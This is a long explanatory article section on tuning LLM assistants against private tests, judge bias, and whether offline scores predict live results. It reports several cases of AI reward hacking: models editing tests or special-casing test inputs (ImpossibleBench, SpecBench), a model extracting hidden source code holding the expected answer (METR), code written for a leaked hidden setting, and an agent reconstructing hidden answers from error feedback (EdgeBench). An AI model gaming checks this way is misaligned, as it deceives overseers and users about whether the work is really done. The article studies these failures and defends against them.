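Trivedy says that both models generalised almost fully to the held-out cases. The results on follow-up questions offer some support for this. Both models passed all six cases afterwards, so no case got worse, and four improved for Sonnet and five for GLM-5. By the coin-toss test, four changes would all go the same way by chance 12.5% of the time, and five would 6.25% of the time. Neither result is significant alone. Together they are more convincing, but the probabilities can't be multiplied because both models answered the same six questions and received similar new instructions. A score of 6/6 is also compatible with a true pass rate as low as 54%, the lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval.

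The eight tool cases show almost nothing. Sonnet had already passed seven, so it could gain only one, and GLM-5 did gain one. The cases also can't rule out harm. If the new instructions had broken one tool request in ten, Sonnet would still have had a 48% chance of passing all seven again. The team would need 29 previously passing cases to have a 95% chance of catching at least one such failure.

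The instructions the agent found are a better reason to believe the improvement is real. One was "Do not ask for details the user already supplied", which is good advice for almost any assistant. Another was to use reasonable defaults when the request clearly implies them. That could go wrong in the refund shop if a customer has bought two kettles and the assistant guesses which one she means. A test would reveal this only if it included such a customer.

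Trivedy's post recommends logging every run with LangSmith, a product LangChain sells for storing and analysing traces, so the company benefits if readers take up the method. But it also published the raw counts and a research version of the code, so readers can judge the evidence and try the method themselves.

### Training the model on the grader's scores

Reinforcement learning changes the model's internal numbers, or weights. The model attempts the same case several times, the grader scores each attempt, and the training program makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The usual method learns only from the scores, unlike an agent that reads traces.

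Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with one such method. Each training step used 12 attempts at each of four cases, so 500 steps took 24,000 graded runs. If the shop trained a model this way on its 60 optimisation emails, the model would attempt each email 400 times.

Training raised Qwen3 8B's average score by 3.7 points, compared with 9.6 for GEPA, which rewrites prompts, although training did better on a mathematics exam. The method that can change the most therefore doesn't always produce the largest gain. This result covers only one small model and one training method, so it doesn't show that rewriting prompts usually works better.

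| | Prompt search | Harness editing | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Wording of the prompts | Prompts, tools, memory and program code | The model's weights |
| Feedback | Scores, traces and graders' comments | Scores, traces and code of all earlier versions | Scores |
| Use of the test | About 1,800 to 7,100 runs per task (Agrawal and colleagues) | 109 harnesses on 250 problems (Lee and colleagues, mathematics) | 24,000 runs per task (Agrawal and colleagues) |

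For free text, the reward often comes from an LLM judge with a rubric, and equals the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + judge's bias + random noise

Random errors in the judge's scores largely average out over thousands of runs, but training can raise the score either by improving the answers or by exploiting the judge's biases. If the judge favours long answers, or answers that claim to be good, the model can learn to write those. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an early case in which models got undeserved scores by adding wordy evaluations of their own work.

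*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model against a cheap judge with a fixed rubric and occasionally checked the answers with a separate judge that cost 20 times as much. As training went on, the expensive judge's scores rose and then fell, while the cheap judge's kept improving. The cheap judge also gave credit for more and more criteria that the model's answers hadn't met. A constant bias in the cheap judge wouldn't explain why the expensive judge's scores fell, because it would only inflate the cheap judge's scores by a fixed amount.

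Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with reward models. This result is more direct evidence about rubrics than the rubric-editing experiments described earlier. But the expensive judge is still a stand-in for people and may have biases of its own.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting the grader or the task set-up. It can happen during training, but a finished model may also do it while working on a single task.

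*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models cheat on coding tests. It took existing coding problems and changed their tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function says that 7 isn't prime. The models were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that the model had cheated.

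GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems in one set of altered bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench, but only 2.9% in a similar set of shorter programming exercises. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass. The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. On another set of exercises, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest wording, and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain if a test contradicted the instructions.

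Allowing several submissions, with feedback on which tests had failed, raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench problems from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the contradictory problems from 33% to 38%. Letting models hand an impossible task to a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory problems from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

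A model can pass these tasks only by cheating, so the rates don't show how often models cheat on tasks they can solve. The models tested are also from 2025. But some private tests contain accidental contradictions, as Arize's did.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) uses 89 ordinary coding tasks and plants a weakness in each, so a program can detect whether an agent exploits it.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to build 30 large programs, such as a database, and lets them see tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check whether the same features work in combination, as the written specification requires. The agents passed nearly all of the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Instead of a working compiler, one agent wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised test inputs.

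Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That seems too strong, because an honest programmer could also write features that work separately and fail together. The result is equally misleading for someone relying on the visible tests. The largest gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

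### How cheating changes a score

In June 2026 the research group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

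| How METR counts a detected cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. They differ so much partly because leaving out the cheats removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which strongly influence the estimate.

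The refund test involves the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose the assistant handles 70 emails properly, fails 22, and passes 8 by exploiting the grader. Its score is 70% if the shop counts the 8 as failures, 78% if it counts them as successes, and 76% if it leaves them out. The score therefore depends on a rule, written or not, about what counts as a legitimate success.

The right rule depends on what the user wants to know. The shop wants to know what will happen to its customers, so it should count the 8 as failures. The choice is harder for someone who wants to know what the model is capable of, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. All three rules count undetected cheating as success.

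METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. It also points out that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Can a system become better than its test?

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that a self-improving agent can never become better than its test. The loop keeps whichever version scores higher, so it can't distinguish between the best versions once they all score about the same. In their experiments, long searches with a fixed test stalled.

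The argument is right about selection, because if two versions of the refund assistant both pass all 100 emails, the test can't show which is better. But either version could still have abilities the test doesn't measure. An assistant tuned on kettle refunds may learn to read the policy more carefully, and so handle sofa refunds better too.

How much the unmeasured skill improves depends on how closely it goes along with the score. If the two have a straight-line relationship across the versions that the agent produces, then

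expected gain in the other skill = r × (σ₂ / σ₁) × gain in the score

Here r is the correlation between the score and the other skill, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations across versions. Suppose scores on the test vary by 4 points and success with sofas by 6, with a correlation of 0.5. Each real point gained on the test then raises success with sofas by an expected 0.75 points. With no correlation, tuning doesn't help with sofas, and with a negative one it makes the assistant worse at them. Once the score reaches 100, this source of improvement ends.

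Several experiments have found skills that transfer:

- Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose by 9.0 points, not far below the 12.2 from tuning for GPT-4.1 Mini directly.
- Lee and colleagues' harness for classifying text averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-designed alternative. Their harness for mathematics raised scores on new problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which had played no part in the search.
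- *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports a gain of 5.9 points on a test of agents after tuning on tasks from a different simulated world.

Other results are less encouraging. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports "positive but selective transfer" to tests its search had not used, with the strongest transfer from long tasks involving tools. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tested a tuned harness on three new kinds of text classification. On two of them, it did slightly better than the original with one attempt, but not with two attempts. With 64 attempts, the original found the right answer at least once in 6 to 11 percentage points more of the cases. The tuned harness seems to have made the model's answers less varied. In Ding and colleagues' study, five tuned harnesses did worse than the originals even on held-out tasks from the same benchmark.

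*SpecBench* reports that stronger and weaker models scored almost the same on the visible tests, but the stronger ones did much better on the hidden tests. So a system can be considerably better than its test shows. But the stronger models already had that ability, and further search against the visible tests didn't reliably add to it.

Iacob and colleagues' solution is to improve the test along with the agent. Their system keeps its AI graders fixed for a while, then compares new graders with the old ones on a set of examples with known answers. A new grader replaces an old one only if it is clearly more accurate. The system then erases all the old grader's scores, because they aren't comparable with the new grader's.

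They tried this on an agent that writes scientific papers, with four AI reviewers deciding which to accept. The average acceptance rate was 21.8% for an agent tuned against a fixed grader and 38.8% for one tuned with changing graders, at a similar cost. One of the four reviewers came from their own system, but without it the rates are still 25.7% and 42.0%. The reviewers disagreed widely, with one accepting 2% of the second agent's papers and another accepting 81%. No person judged the papers, so the result shows that the agent got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but not whether it wrote better papers.

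The gains were smaller for mathematical proofs. The best agent averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system, but it earned full marks on fewer problems (48.3% against 55.0%). Iacob and colleagues describe these as early results from short searches.

They also acknowledge that the known answers impose a limit. A new grader is tested on those examples, so it can't be accepted for recognising a quality they don't cover. In the refund shop, the known answers are the verdicts of the head of customer support. An agent could invent harder emails about sofas for her to judge, but she would still have to decide the right answers.

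## Does a higher private score predict better results in use?

The refund shop wants fewer customers to write again, so its private score helps only if versions that score higher also reduce repeat messages. Few firms have published evidence on whether their own test scores predict results in use. The published results range from no measurable link to a very strong one, and the strongest links come from tests that measure nearly the same thing as the live outcome.

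### Comparing score changes with live results

To measure the link, the shop would run an A/B test for every new version, giving the old version to one random group of customers and the new version to another. For each test, it would record the change in the private score and the change in the share of customers who don't need to write again. After enough tests, it could calculate the correlation between the two changes.

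Most firms have too few releases to tell whether a higher private score predicts better results in use. With 10 releases and a correlation of 0.6 between scores and results, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, so there might be no link. With 40 releases and the same correlation, it runs from about 0.35 to 0.77.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, points out that checking a judge against people doesn't establish whether higher scores predict better results in use. The judge may agree perfectly with the head of customer support about which replies are clear, even if clearer replies don't make customers any less likely to write again. Finding that customers who get high-scoring replies write again less often isn't enough either. Easy emails may produce both good replies and satisfied customers, and a better score on the hard ones might change nothing.

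Measurement error also makes the link look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's invented example of a support agent, true changes in the score explain 60% of the variation in true live effects. But only 80% of the variation in measured scores is real, and only 50% of the variation in measured live results. Measured changes in the score would therefore appear to explain only 24% of the variation in measured live effects (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6). If the firm knows how large its measurement errors are, it can subtract them and recover something close to the 60%.

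A firm that knows how private scores relate to A/B results can work out which releases still need an A/B test. In the same example, it could release any version that gains at least 2.94 points, drop any that loses at least 3.02, and run A/B tests on the rest. Each decision made without an A/B test would have at most a 10% chance of being wrong. But only 20% of versions would gain or lose that much, so even this fairly good test would replace just one A/B test in five.

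The past releases also have to resemble the next one. Schultzberg constructs a case in which the score and the live result show no link within either of two kinds of change, but have a squared correlation of 0.81 when the two kinds are combined. This could happen if new models usually raised both a lot, while prompt edits usually raised both a little. The link may also weaken over time, and a firm that releases high-scoring versions without A/B tests won't find out. Schultzberg suggests running A/B tests on a random sample of those versions.

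### Booking.com, Airbnb and Amazon

The best-known attempt to measure the link predates products built on language models. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) reviewed the models that the travel site Booking.com used for jobs such as recommending hotels and guessing who was travelling with family. According to Data Science Central's *Surprise*, the paper compared an old model with a new one in 23 cases and found a correlation of −0.1 between the change in accuracy on stored data and the effect on the share of visitors who booked, measured in randomised trials.

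With 23 comparisons, the standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.3. A strong link is therefore unlikely, unless noise in the trials hid much of it, but a modest one is possible. Bernardi and colleagues gave four possible reasons for the result:

- The model may already have been so good that further accuracy had no business value.
- The old and new models may have agreed about most customers, so that few people saw any difference.
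- Very accurate predictions can unsettle customers.
- The model may have improved on the wrong measure. One learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a customer was viewing. Customers clicked on them to compare, but the choice overwhelmed them and hurt bookings.

The fourth reason is a proxy failure, while the second can simply make a real benefit harder to detect. A blog post about the paper, also called *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), reports that when Booking.com deliberately made its site respond about 30% more slowly, the share of visitors who booked fell by about 0.5%. Accuracy scores don't measure speed, so a more accurate model could lose bookings just by being slow.

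Eppo's *machine learning teams are ab experimentation teams* reports a similar experience at Airbnb, where the ranking team compared 20 versions of its model and found only a loose correlation between offline scores and live results. Most versions did very well offline but had no effect on live results. Eppo sells software for A/B tests, so it benefits when firms distrust offline scores.

Amazon found a much stronger link. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, compared 114 pairs of models that rank search results. For the live comparison, they mixed both models' results into one list and counted how many products shoppers bought from each. For the offline test, they replayed about two million real searches and checked how high each model ranked the products that people had bought. The best offline measures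 predicted the live winner in 94% of pairs (95% interval, 88% to 97%).

That test had two advantages over Booking.com's. It used purchases to predict purchases, and it only had to predict which model would win, not by how much. Small changes to the test also greatly affected its accuracy. When Amazon's researchers scored models by each product's estimated probability of purchase, the test picked the live winner in only 62% to 75% of pairs, yet this version was slightly better at finding statistically significant differences between models.

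### Evidence from language-model products

Very few published studies compare score changes with live results across many versions of a language-model product. The most detailed is *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, about a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. Microsoft compared five in-house tests with the results of 20 A/B tests, which it analysed in two phases because the product changed in between. The table gives rank correlations, which show how similarly two measures rank the versions.

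| In-house test | Live outcome | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests (total score) | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests (total score) | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Augmented HumanEval (accuracy) | Suggested characters still there after 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Output View Kind (times it suggests nothing) | Suggested characters still there after 5 minutes | 0.28 | −0.19 |
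| Pseudo-Online Evaluation (acceptances per rejection) | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Qualitative Must-Haves (cases passed) | Suggested characters still there after 5 minutes | Too few data | 0.06 |

Each of these correlations comes from only 8 to 10 A/B tests, and none is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Even for Pseudo-Online Evaluation, the most promising test, the interval runs from −0.95 to −0.09 in the first phase and from −0.92 to 0.34 in the second. Versions with a high total on Simulation Tests tended to annoy programmers more. Microsoft thinks the total may partly reflect how often a version makes suggestions, whether or not anyone wants them.

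The in-house tests may still be more useful than the table suggests. Microsoft did more than 200 reinforcement-learning runs but tried only 24 versions on users in A/B tests, after checking candidates offline. It also stopped four of those A/B tests early, mostly because the versions were clearly doing worse, and left them out of the correlations. If the in-house tests were good at catching terrible versions, the correlations wouldn't show it, because few terrible versions were left to compare.

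Copilot's results also depended on things outside the model. One new model increased dismissed suggestions by 12% when Microsoft changed nothing else. After Microsoft also changed how the editor handles and displays suggestions, the same model reduced them by 10%, although that fall isn't statistically significant after correction. A private test of the model's output alone would give the same score both times.

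*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a far stronger link. Across 10 versions of a model, an offline score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave "Love" reactions. The standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.80 to 0.99. But the offline score came from a model trained to predict those same reactions. The paper warns that not all signals from users are so predictable, and a user can love an answer that is wrong.

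Two other, less detailed studies found similar results. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language model scored proposed business strategies, and its overall scores had a correlation of 0.67 with A/B test results. However, scoring proposals is different from grading an assistant's answers. *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (2026) found that improvements in a language model's relevance scores generally went with more clicks and purchases, but the link was weak for systems that choose adverts based on people's past behaviour.

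In Schultzberg's own data, the test measured something different from the outcome and predicted it poorly. He took 183 old headline experiments from the website Upworthy, where the outcome was clicks, and had a language model rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Changes in the rating explained only about 2% of the variation in the live effects, even after correction for noise. Under his rule, a headline could skip the A/B test only if its rating rose by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

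Even a test that matches the outcome can predict poorly if users react to the new version. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that an offline test gives every model the same prompts, whereas real users change what they write to suit the model they have. Last year's 100 emails can't show how customers would adapt to a new version of the refund assistant. If it started asking for order numbers, customers might learn to include them, which would make later emails easier. If it became annoying, they might write only "let me talk to a person".

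### Can a team do without formal tests?

Anthropic says that when users complain that an agent has got worse, teams without tests can't tell a real decline from noise. Husain came to a similar view while working on Rechat's assistant.

Anthropic also supplies the best counterexamples, two coding agents that people were using before their teams built tests. Its own agent, Claude Code, started with quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. The team added tests later, first for narrow qualities such as concise answers and then for harder ones such as whether code was needlessly complicated. The team behind Bolt began building tests when many people were already using its agent. Anthropic accepts that a team can get "surprisingly far" with manual testing, staff use and intuition.

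These examples show that a product can succeed before it has formal tests. They are weaker evidence that it can go without tests permanently, since both teams eventually built some. Teams that relied on feedback and failed are also less likely to appear in a guide. Neither side compares similar teams with and without tests.

The disagreement is partly about what "evaluation" means. Husain and Shankar include human review and live experiments, so by their definition a team that carefully studies its users' feedback is already evaluating. Even their advice against writing tests first assumes that people read real outputs from the start. The remaining dispute is over how soon a team needs a fixed set of cases to rerun after every change.

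Staff feedback works well for Claude Code because Anthropic's programmers are typical users of a coding tool. The refund shop's employees aren't typical of the customers who email it, and the shop has too few customers to test every edit on them. Suppose 20% of customers currently write again. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 17%, the shop would need about 2,600 emails for each version. At 1,000 refund emails a month, one A/B test would take more than five months. A test on 100 old emails takes minutes, though it is a poor substitute.

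### Who says that tests pay?

OpenAI tells business leaders that evaluations offer "a measurable path to higher ROI", or return on investment, but gives no figures. It also says that evaluations don't replace A/B tests for products that outside customers use. Anthropic claims that a team with evaluations can adopt a new model in days, while competitors without them need weeks. Both companies sell models, so they gain when customers upgrade quickly.

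Most of the other published success stories, such as those from LangChain and Arize, also come from firms with something to sell, and so does Nadella's claim of lasting advantage. These claims may be true, but firms whose tests made no difference have little reason to write about it. Microsoft's Copilot paper is more credible because it reports weak correlations for the company's own tests.

Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, buys AI rather than selling models or testing tools. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Moneda and Alcobaça, 2026) describes support agents that the bank developed with carefully checked LLM judges. In A/B testing, the agent for questions about card delivery raised transactional Net Promoter Score by 37 points. This score is the share of customers who would recommend the service after a contact, minus the share who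 would not. AI Engineer (2026), reporting on a talk by Gupta, gives an average gain of 26 points across five agents.

These are large gains in what customers reported. But Nubank also improved the information its agents receive and the way it trains them. The A/B test shows that the resulting agent was better, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from testing.

### When every engineer has a separate test

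A firm can have many tests and still not know whether its product is improving. The blog essay *Shadow Evals* describes three engineers who all report that their latest prompt change improved quality. Each has a different score, from different test cases on a different laptop, and nobody else can reproduce the scores.

The engineers have good reasons for working this way. A shared suite of 1,000 cases might take an hour to run, and most of them have nothing to do with the fault an engineer is trying to fix. She can pick 50 relevant cases and get an answer in three minutes. But once she moves on, nobody else ever runs those 50 cases, so the next prompt change may bring the fault back without anyone noticing.

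The essay proposes using a score in a decision only if a colleague can reproduce it from the firm's shared files. It recommends moving useful private cases into a shared suite divided into named groups. Each group should have an owner and a note on why each case is there. The suite should run automatically on every proposed change and block those that fail. The essay warns against relying on a single total, because a gain on common requests can hide a loss on rare ones. This is one writer's advice, without data, but keeping tests unshared would also prevent a firm from measuring whether its scores predict anything. If the refund shop's engineers each kept their own emails, there would be no common score to compare with the A/B tests.

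Rejecting changes that lower a shared score is useful only to the extent that the score predicts results in use. If Microsoft had automatically rejected every version that lowered the total on Simulation Tests, it might have favoured the versions whose suggestions programmers dismissed most often.

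## Which safeguards limit over-optimisation, and what do they cost?

Overfitting and proxy failure need different safeguards. The refund shop can limit overfitting by hiding some of its emails from whoever does the tuning and replacing the hidden ones now and then. To catch a proxy failure, it needs information that isn't in the score.

### A final set that stays closed

The shop tunes on 60 emails and holds out 40, but if it uses the 40 to choose between finalists, those emails become part of the tuning too. The usual remedy is to keep a third set that the shop doesn't use until it has tuned on the first set and used the second to choose which version to release.

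In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading models improve programs for graphics chips by hill-climbing on a few settings. He then ran the winners in a setting the search had never used. Of 53 programs that had beaten the original, 16 showed almost no gain there, ran slower than the original or gave wrong results. Two of the 16 had reached the limits of the hardware. In nine others, the model had tuned the program for the scored settings and neglected the rest, although nobody had told it to game the test.

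A final set works only if nobody describes it to the tuner. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally mentioned the hidden setting, and for each of those tasks at least one model wrote special code for that setting, which then passed the hidden test. Telling models not to game the test didn't help much. The instructions for one task forbade building the settings into the program as fixed values, so the model wrote a program that read the setting while running and then treated the measured setting differently.

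These safeguards mainly take the expert's time. At five minutes per email, labelling another 100 takes the head of customer support more than eight hours. Even then, a final set of 100 could reveal a severe drop in quality but not confirm a small improvement, because it would reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more between two versions. This assumes that the versions get different results on about 17 emails.

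### How much each look reveals

The shop can also limit how often the tuner sees a score from the held-out set, and how much each score reveals. Ten yes-or-no answers can come in 1,024 different sequences, and any guarantee has to cover them all because each could lead to a different final version. By Gallego's formula, the shop would need about 530 cases to be 95% sure that ten such answers hadn't inflated the score by more than 10 points. With the detailed numerical feedback in his own experiments, it would need about 67,000. Both are worst-case figures, but they show that the detail of the feedback matters as well as how often the tuner gets it.

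In an extreme example from the *EdgeBench* (2026) stress tests, an agent received the size of its error on every hidden case, treated the errors as equations, and worked out the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. The shop should therefore never give a tuning agent email-by-email results from the held-out set. Without these results, the tuning agent loses some useful clues, but it can still read every trace from the optimisation set.

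### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions. It hides small rises in the score, many of which are luck:

1. The organiser sets a margin and records the best score so far.
2. The organiser runs each new version on the hidden cases.
3. If the new score beats the best by more than the margin, the organiser reveals it, rounded, and it becomes the new best.
4. Otherwise the entrant sees only the old best score again.

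The majority-vote attack relies on learning which random lists scored slightly better than others, and the Ladder hides most of that information. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to the Ladder and ran it on 4,000 hidden answers. The attack inflated the score no more than one would expect from picking the luckiest of the same number of random lists. They also used the Ladder to rescore the real Kaggle entries mentioned earlier, and the ranking hardly changed.

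In one version of the method, the margin adjusts itself:

margin = s / √n

Here n is the number of cases, and s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the new version and the best one. Suppose the result changes on 25 of the shop's 100 emails, and nearly as many get worse as get better. Then s is about √0.25, or 0.5, and the margin is 0.5 / √100, or 5 points. With 4,000 cases, it would be 0.8 points. With only the 40 held-out emails, it would be about 8 points.

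A 5-point margin rejects most small improvements. A prompt that is really 3 points better would pass only about a third of the time, while a useless edit would pass about one time in six. A wider margin would reject more of both. The shop can partly avoid losing small gains by testing several edits together. Five edits worth 3 points each would usually pass if their effects add up, although the shop wouldn't know which of them had helped.

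The Ladder also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. If five engineers each used a separate Ladder on the same emails and shared what they learned, the shop might need five times as many emails, which it can avoid by using one Ladder for the whole team.

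Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tried an even stricter version on AI agents that build machine-learning models. After each attempt, the agent learned only whether its model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. But every task had at least 5,000 validation cases. With 5,000 cases, 50 attempts and up to seven improvements, the paper's basic formula guarantees that the first accepted score is within 2.4 points of the true score and the seventh within 4.7. With 100 cases, those margins widen to 17 and 33 points.

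Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect overfitting without labelling more cases. One language model summarised a tuned model's strategy in at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. An agent that had never seen the validation data then tried to reproduce the result from the summary. To produce overfitting, the researchers gave the tuning agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. The check flagged all 38 of the badly overfitted models and 6 of the other 64.

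The shop could do something similar by asking an engineer who hasn't seen the emails to write a new prompt from a short summary of the tuned one. The summary would have room for a rule about opened boxes but not for dozens of remarks about particular kettles. The instruction to explain the whole policy in every reply would also fit, so this check wouldn't catch the proxy failure.

### Thresholdout

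Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a method called Thresholdout, which reveals something about the held-out set only when a result seems not to carry over. For each new version, it works like this:

1. It calculates the score on the data used for tuning and the score on the held-out set.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, to which it has added random noise.
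3. If the difference is below the threshold, it reports the score on the tuning data.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it reports the held-out score plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

To test the method, Dwork and colleagues generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random yes-or-no label. No rule could predict the labels of new records more than 50% of the time. They split the records evenly between a training set and a held-out set. A simulated analyst looked for numbers that seemed to predict the label in the training set, kept those that also seemed to predict it in the held-out set, and combined the best 500 into one rule. With an ordinary held-out set, the rule appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on both sets.

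With Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 points, the analyst no longer overfitted to the held-out set, and the reported accuracy was correct to within about 4 points. In a second experiment, where 20 of the numbers were related to the label, the analyst could still find a good rule. Dwork and colleagues used lower settings than their proof requires, so the experiment supports the method in practice but not the formal guarantee.

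The method suits large datasets. With 10,000 records in each half, chance typically makes the two accuracies differ by 0.7 points, so a 4-point threshold causes few false alarms. With the shop's 60 and 40 emails, the typical difference is about 9 points, and a 4-point threshold would cause a false alarm about two-thirds of the time. An 18-point threshold would prevent most false alarms, but it would miss 10 points of overfitting about four times in five. The shop could not obtain the formal guarantee, which would require more than six million held-out emails to answer 50 questions to within 10 points with a budget of five.

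### Replacing the cases

Fresh cases counter overfitting to the old ones and keep the test up to date. *EdgeBench* describes a control task whose official test always used the same random starting point. One run scored 301.5 on that test but averaged about 12 over 100 other trials. The benchmark's developers responded by testing such tasks from several hidden starting points.

The refund shop can draw new emails at random from recent weeks, which will also add emails about sofas that last year's set lacks. It shouldn't add only emails that the assistant got wrong, because the score would then fall even if the assistant hadn't changed. The new emails may also be harder, so the shop has to run the old version on them too. Once it has opened a final set, it can use those emails for tuning and drop any that depend on a policy it no longer has.

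### Sealed audits

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, consider an agent that earns credit for improving itself. A sealed audit is a fixed test that the agent can't choose, change or inspect, apart from the scores it receives. The agent's credit at each step is the fall in its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the answers:

credit at step t = loss before the step − loss after it

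When the credits are added up, every intermediate loss cancels out:

total credit = first loss − last loss

The agent therefore can't accumulate credit by repeatedly getting worse and recovering. If the audit has a limited number of cases, the total credit can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, where Δ is the largest gap between audit loss and true loss for any version the agent could reach.

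Mittal and Gupta describe four conditions under which the guarantee fails:

- The agent gets credit for gains but no penalty for losses. In their experiment, such an agent earned 1.42 in credit while its loss became slightly worse.
- The test uses cases that the agent picked for itself. This overstated progress about 40 times.
- A flexible model can memorise a small audit that the tester keeps reusing. On an audit of 24 cases, a model appeared to improve by 2.39 but actually got worse by 1.50.
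- The agent can reach so many different versions that Δ is too large for the limit to mean anything. This can happen with large neural networks.

The fourth condition is a problem even for a small shop. If the agent could reach only 50 versions, all fixed in advance, an audit of 100 pass/fail emails could still rule out only false improvements of more than 39 points, at 95% confidence.

Mittal and Gupta also used 8,000 queries to attack an audit of 200 cases. When the attacker saw every score, the false improvement was 3.24, about twice the limit of 1.64. Testing on a fresh subsample each time reduced it to 1.37. The Ladder, rounded scores and a single look each reduced it to zero. The attacker gained nothing from the feedback under these three safeguards, but an honest tuner might not learn much from it either.

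"Goodhart-resistant" in the title is true only in a narrow sense, because the guarantee covers the gap between the measured loss and the true loss on the same kind of case. An assistant could make real progress on a sealed audit by writing longer and longer replies if the rubric rewards length. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't certify that an audit captures everything its user cares about.

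### Catching a proxy failure

The shop can't learn from a held-out set whether a higher score is worth having, because the same graders score both sets. To find out, it has to change some part of how it measures.

One option is to use several graders that are unlikely to make the same mistakes, such as a program, LLM judges from different companies and a person. Suppose three judges each pass 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. If a reply has to pass all three, fewer than 1% of bad replies get through, but only 73% of good ones do. The benefit shrinks if all three judges favour long replies. A useless list of links passed all four of Arize's graders. Someone also has to check each new judge against the expert's judgements.

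The shop can also track a second measure that it never uses for tuning, such as the average length of replies or the share of customers who write again. The expensive judge in the rubric-training experiment was such a measure. The second measure loses its value if the shop starts choosing versions by it. Repeat emails reflect the shop's real goal better than reply length does, but a small effect on them takes months to detect.

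Stopping early helps against both failures, and it may give up less improvement than people expect. In the invented example based on Gao and colleagues' curve, true quality peaks at the best of about 1,400 answers, but picking the best of 12 already achieves three-quarters of the gain. The shop doesn't know its own curve, so it needs a rough rule, such as stopping when two rounds of edits in a row fail to beat the Ladder's margin. It will sometimes stop while real improvements remain.

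None of these safeguards replaces having an expert read the outputs, which is how Arize noticed its list of links. In 20 random replies, the head of customer support has an 88% chance of seeing a fault that affects 10% of replies, but only an 18% chance of seeing one that affects 1%. Reading 20 replies takes an hour at three minutes each. She may also get used to the assistant's habits, so it helps to mix in some replies from an older version without telling her which is which.

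When she finds a fault that the rubric rewards, the shop has to revise the rubric and rescore the old version. Suppose the shop adds a 150-word limit, and a new version scores 76 under the revised rubric. The live version scored 84 under the old rubric, but if it scores only 71 under the revised one, the new version is 5 points better. If only the rubric has changed, the shop can regrade its stored replies. If the emails have changed too, it has to run the old version again, which requires the old prompt, harness and model. If the model's maker has withdrawn it, the shop can't make the comparison.

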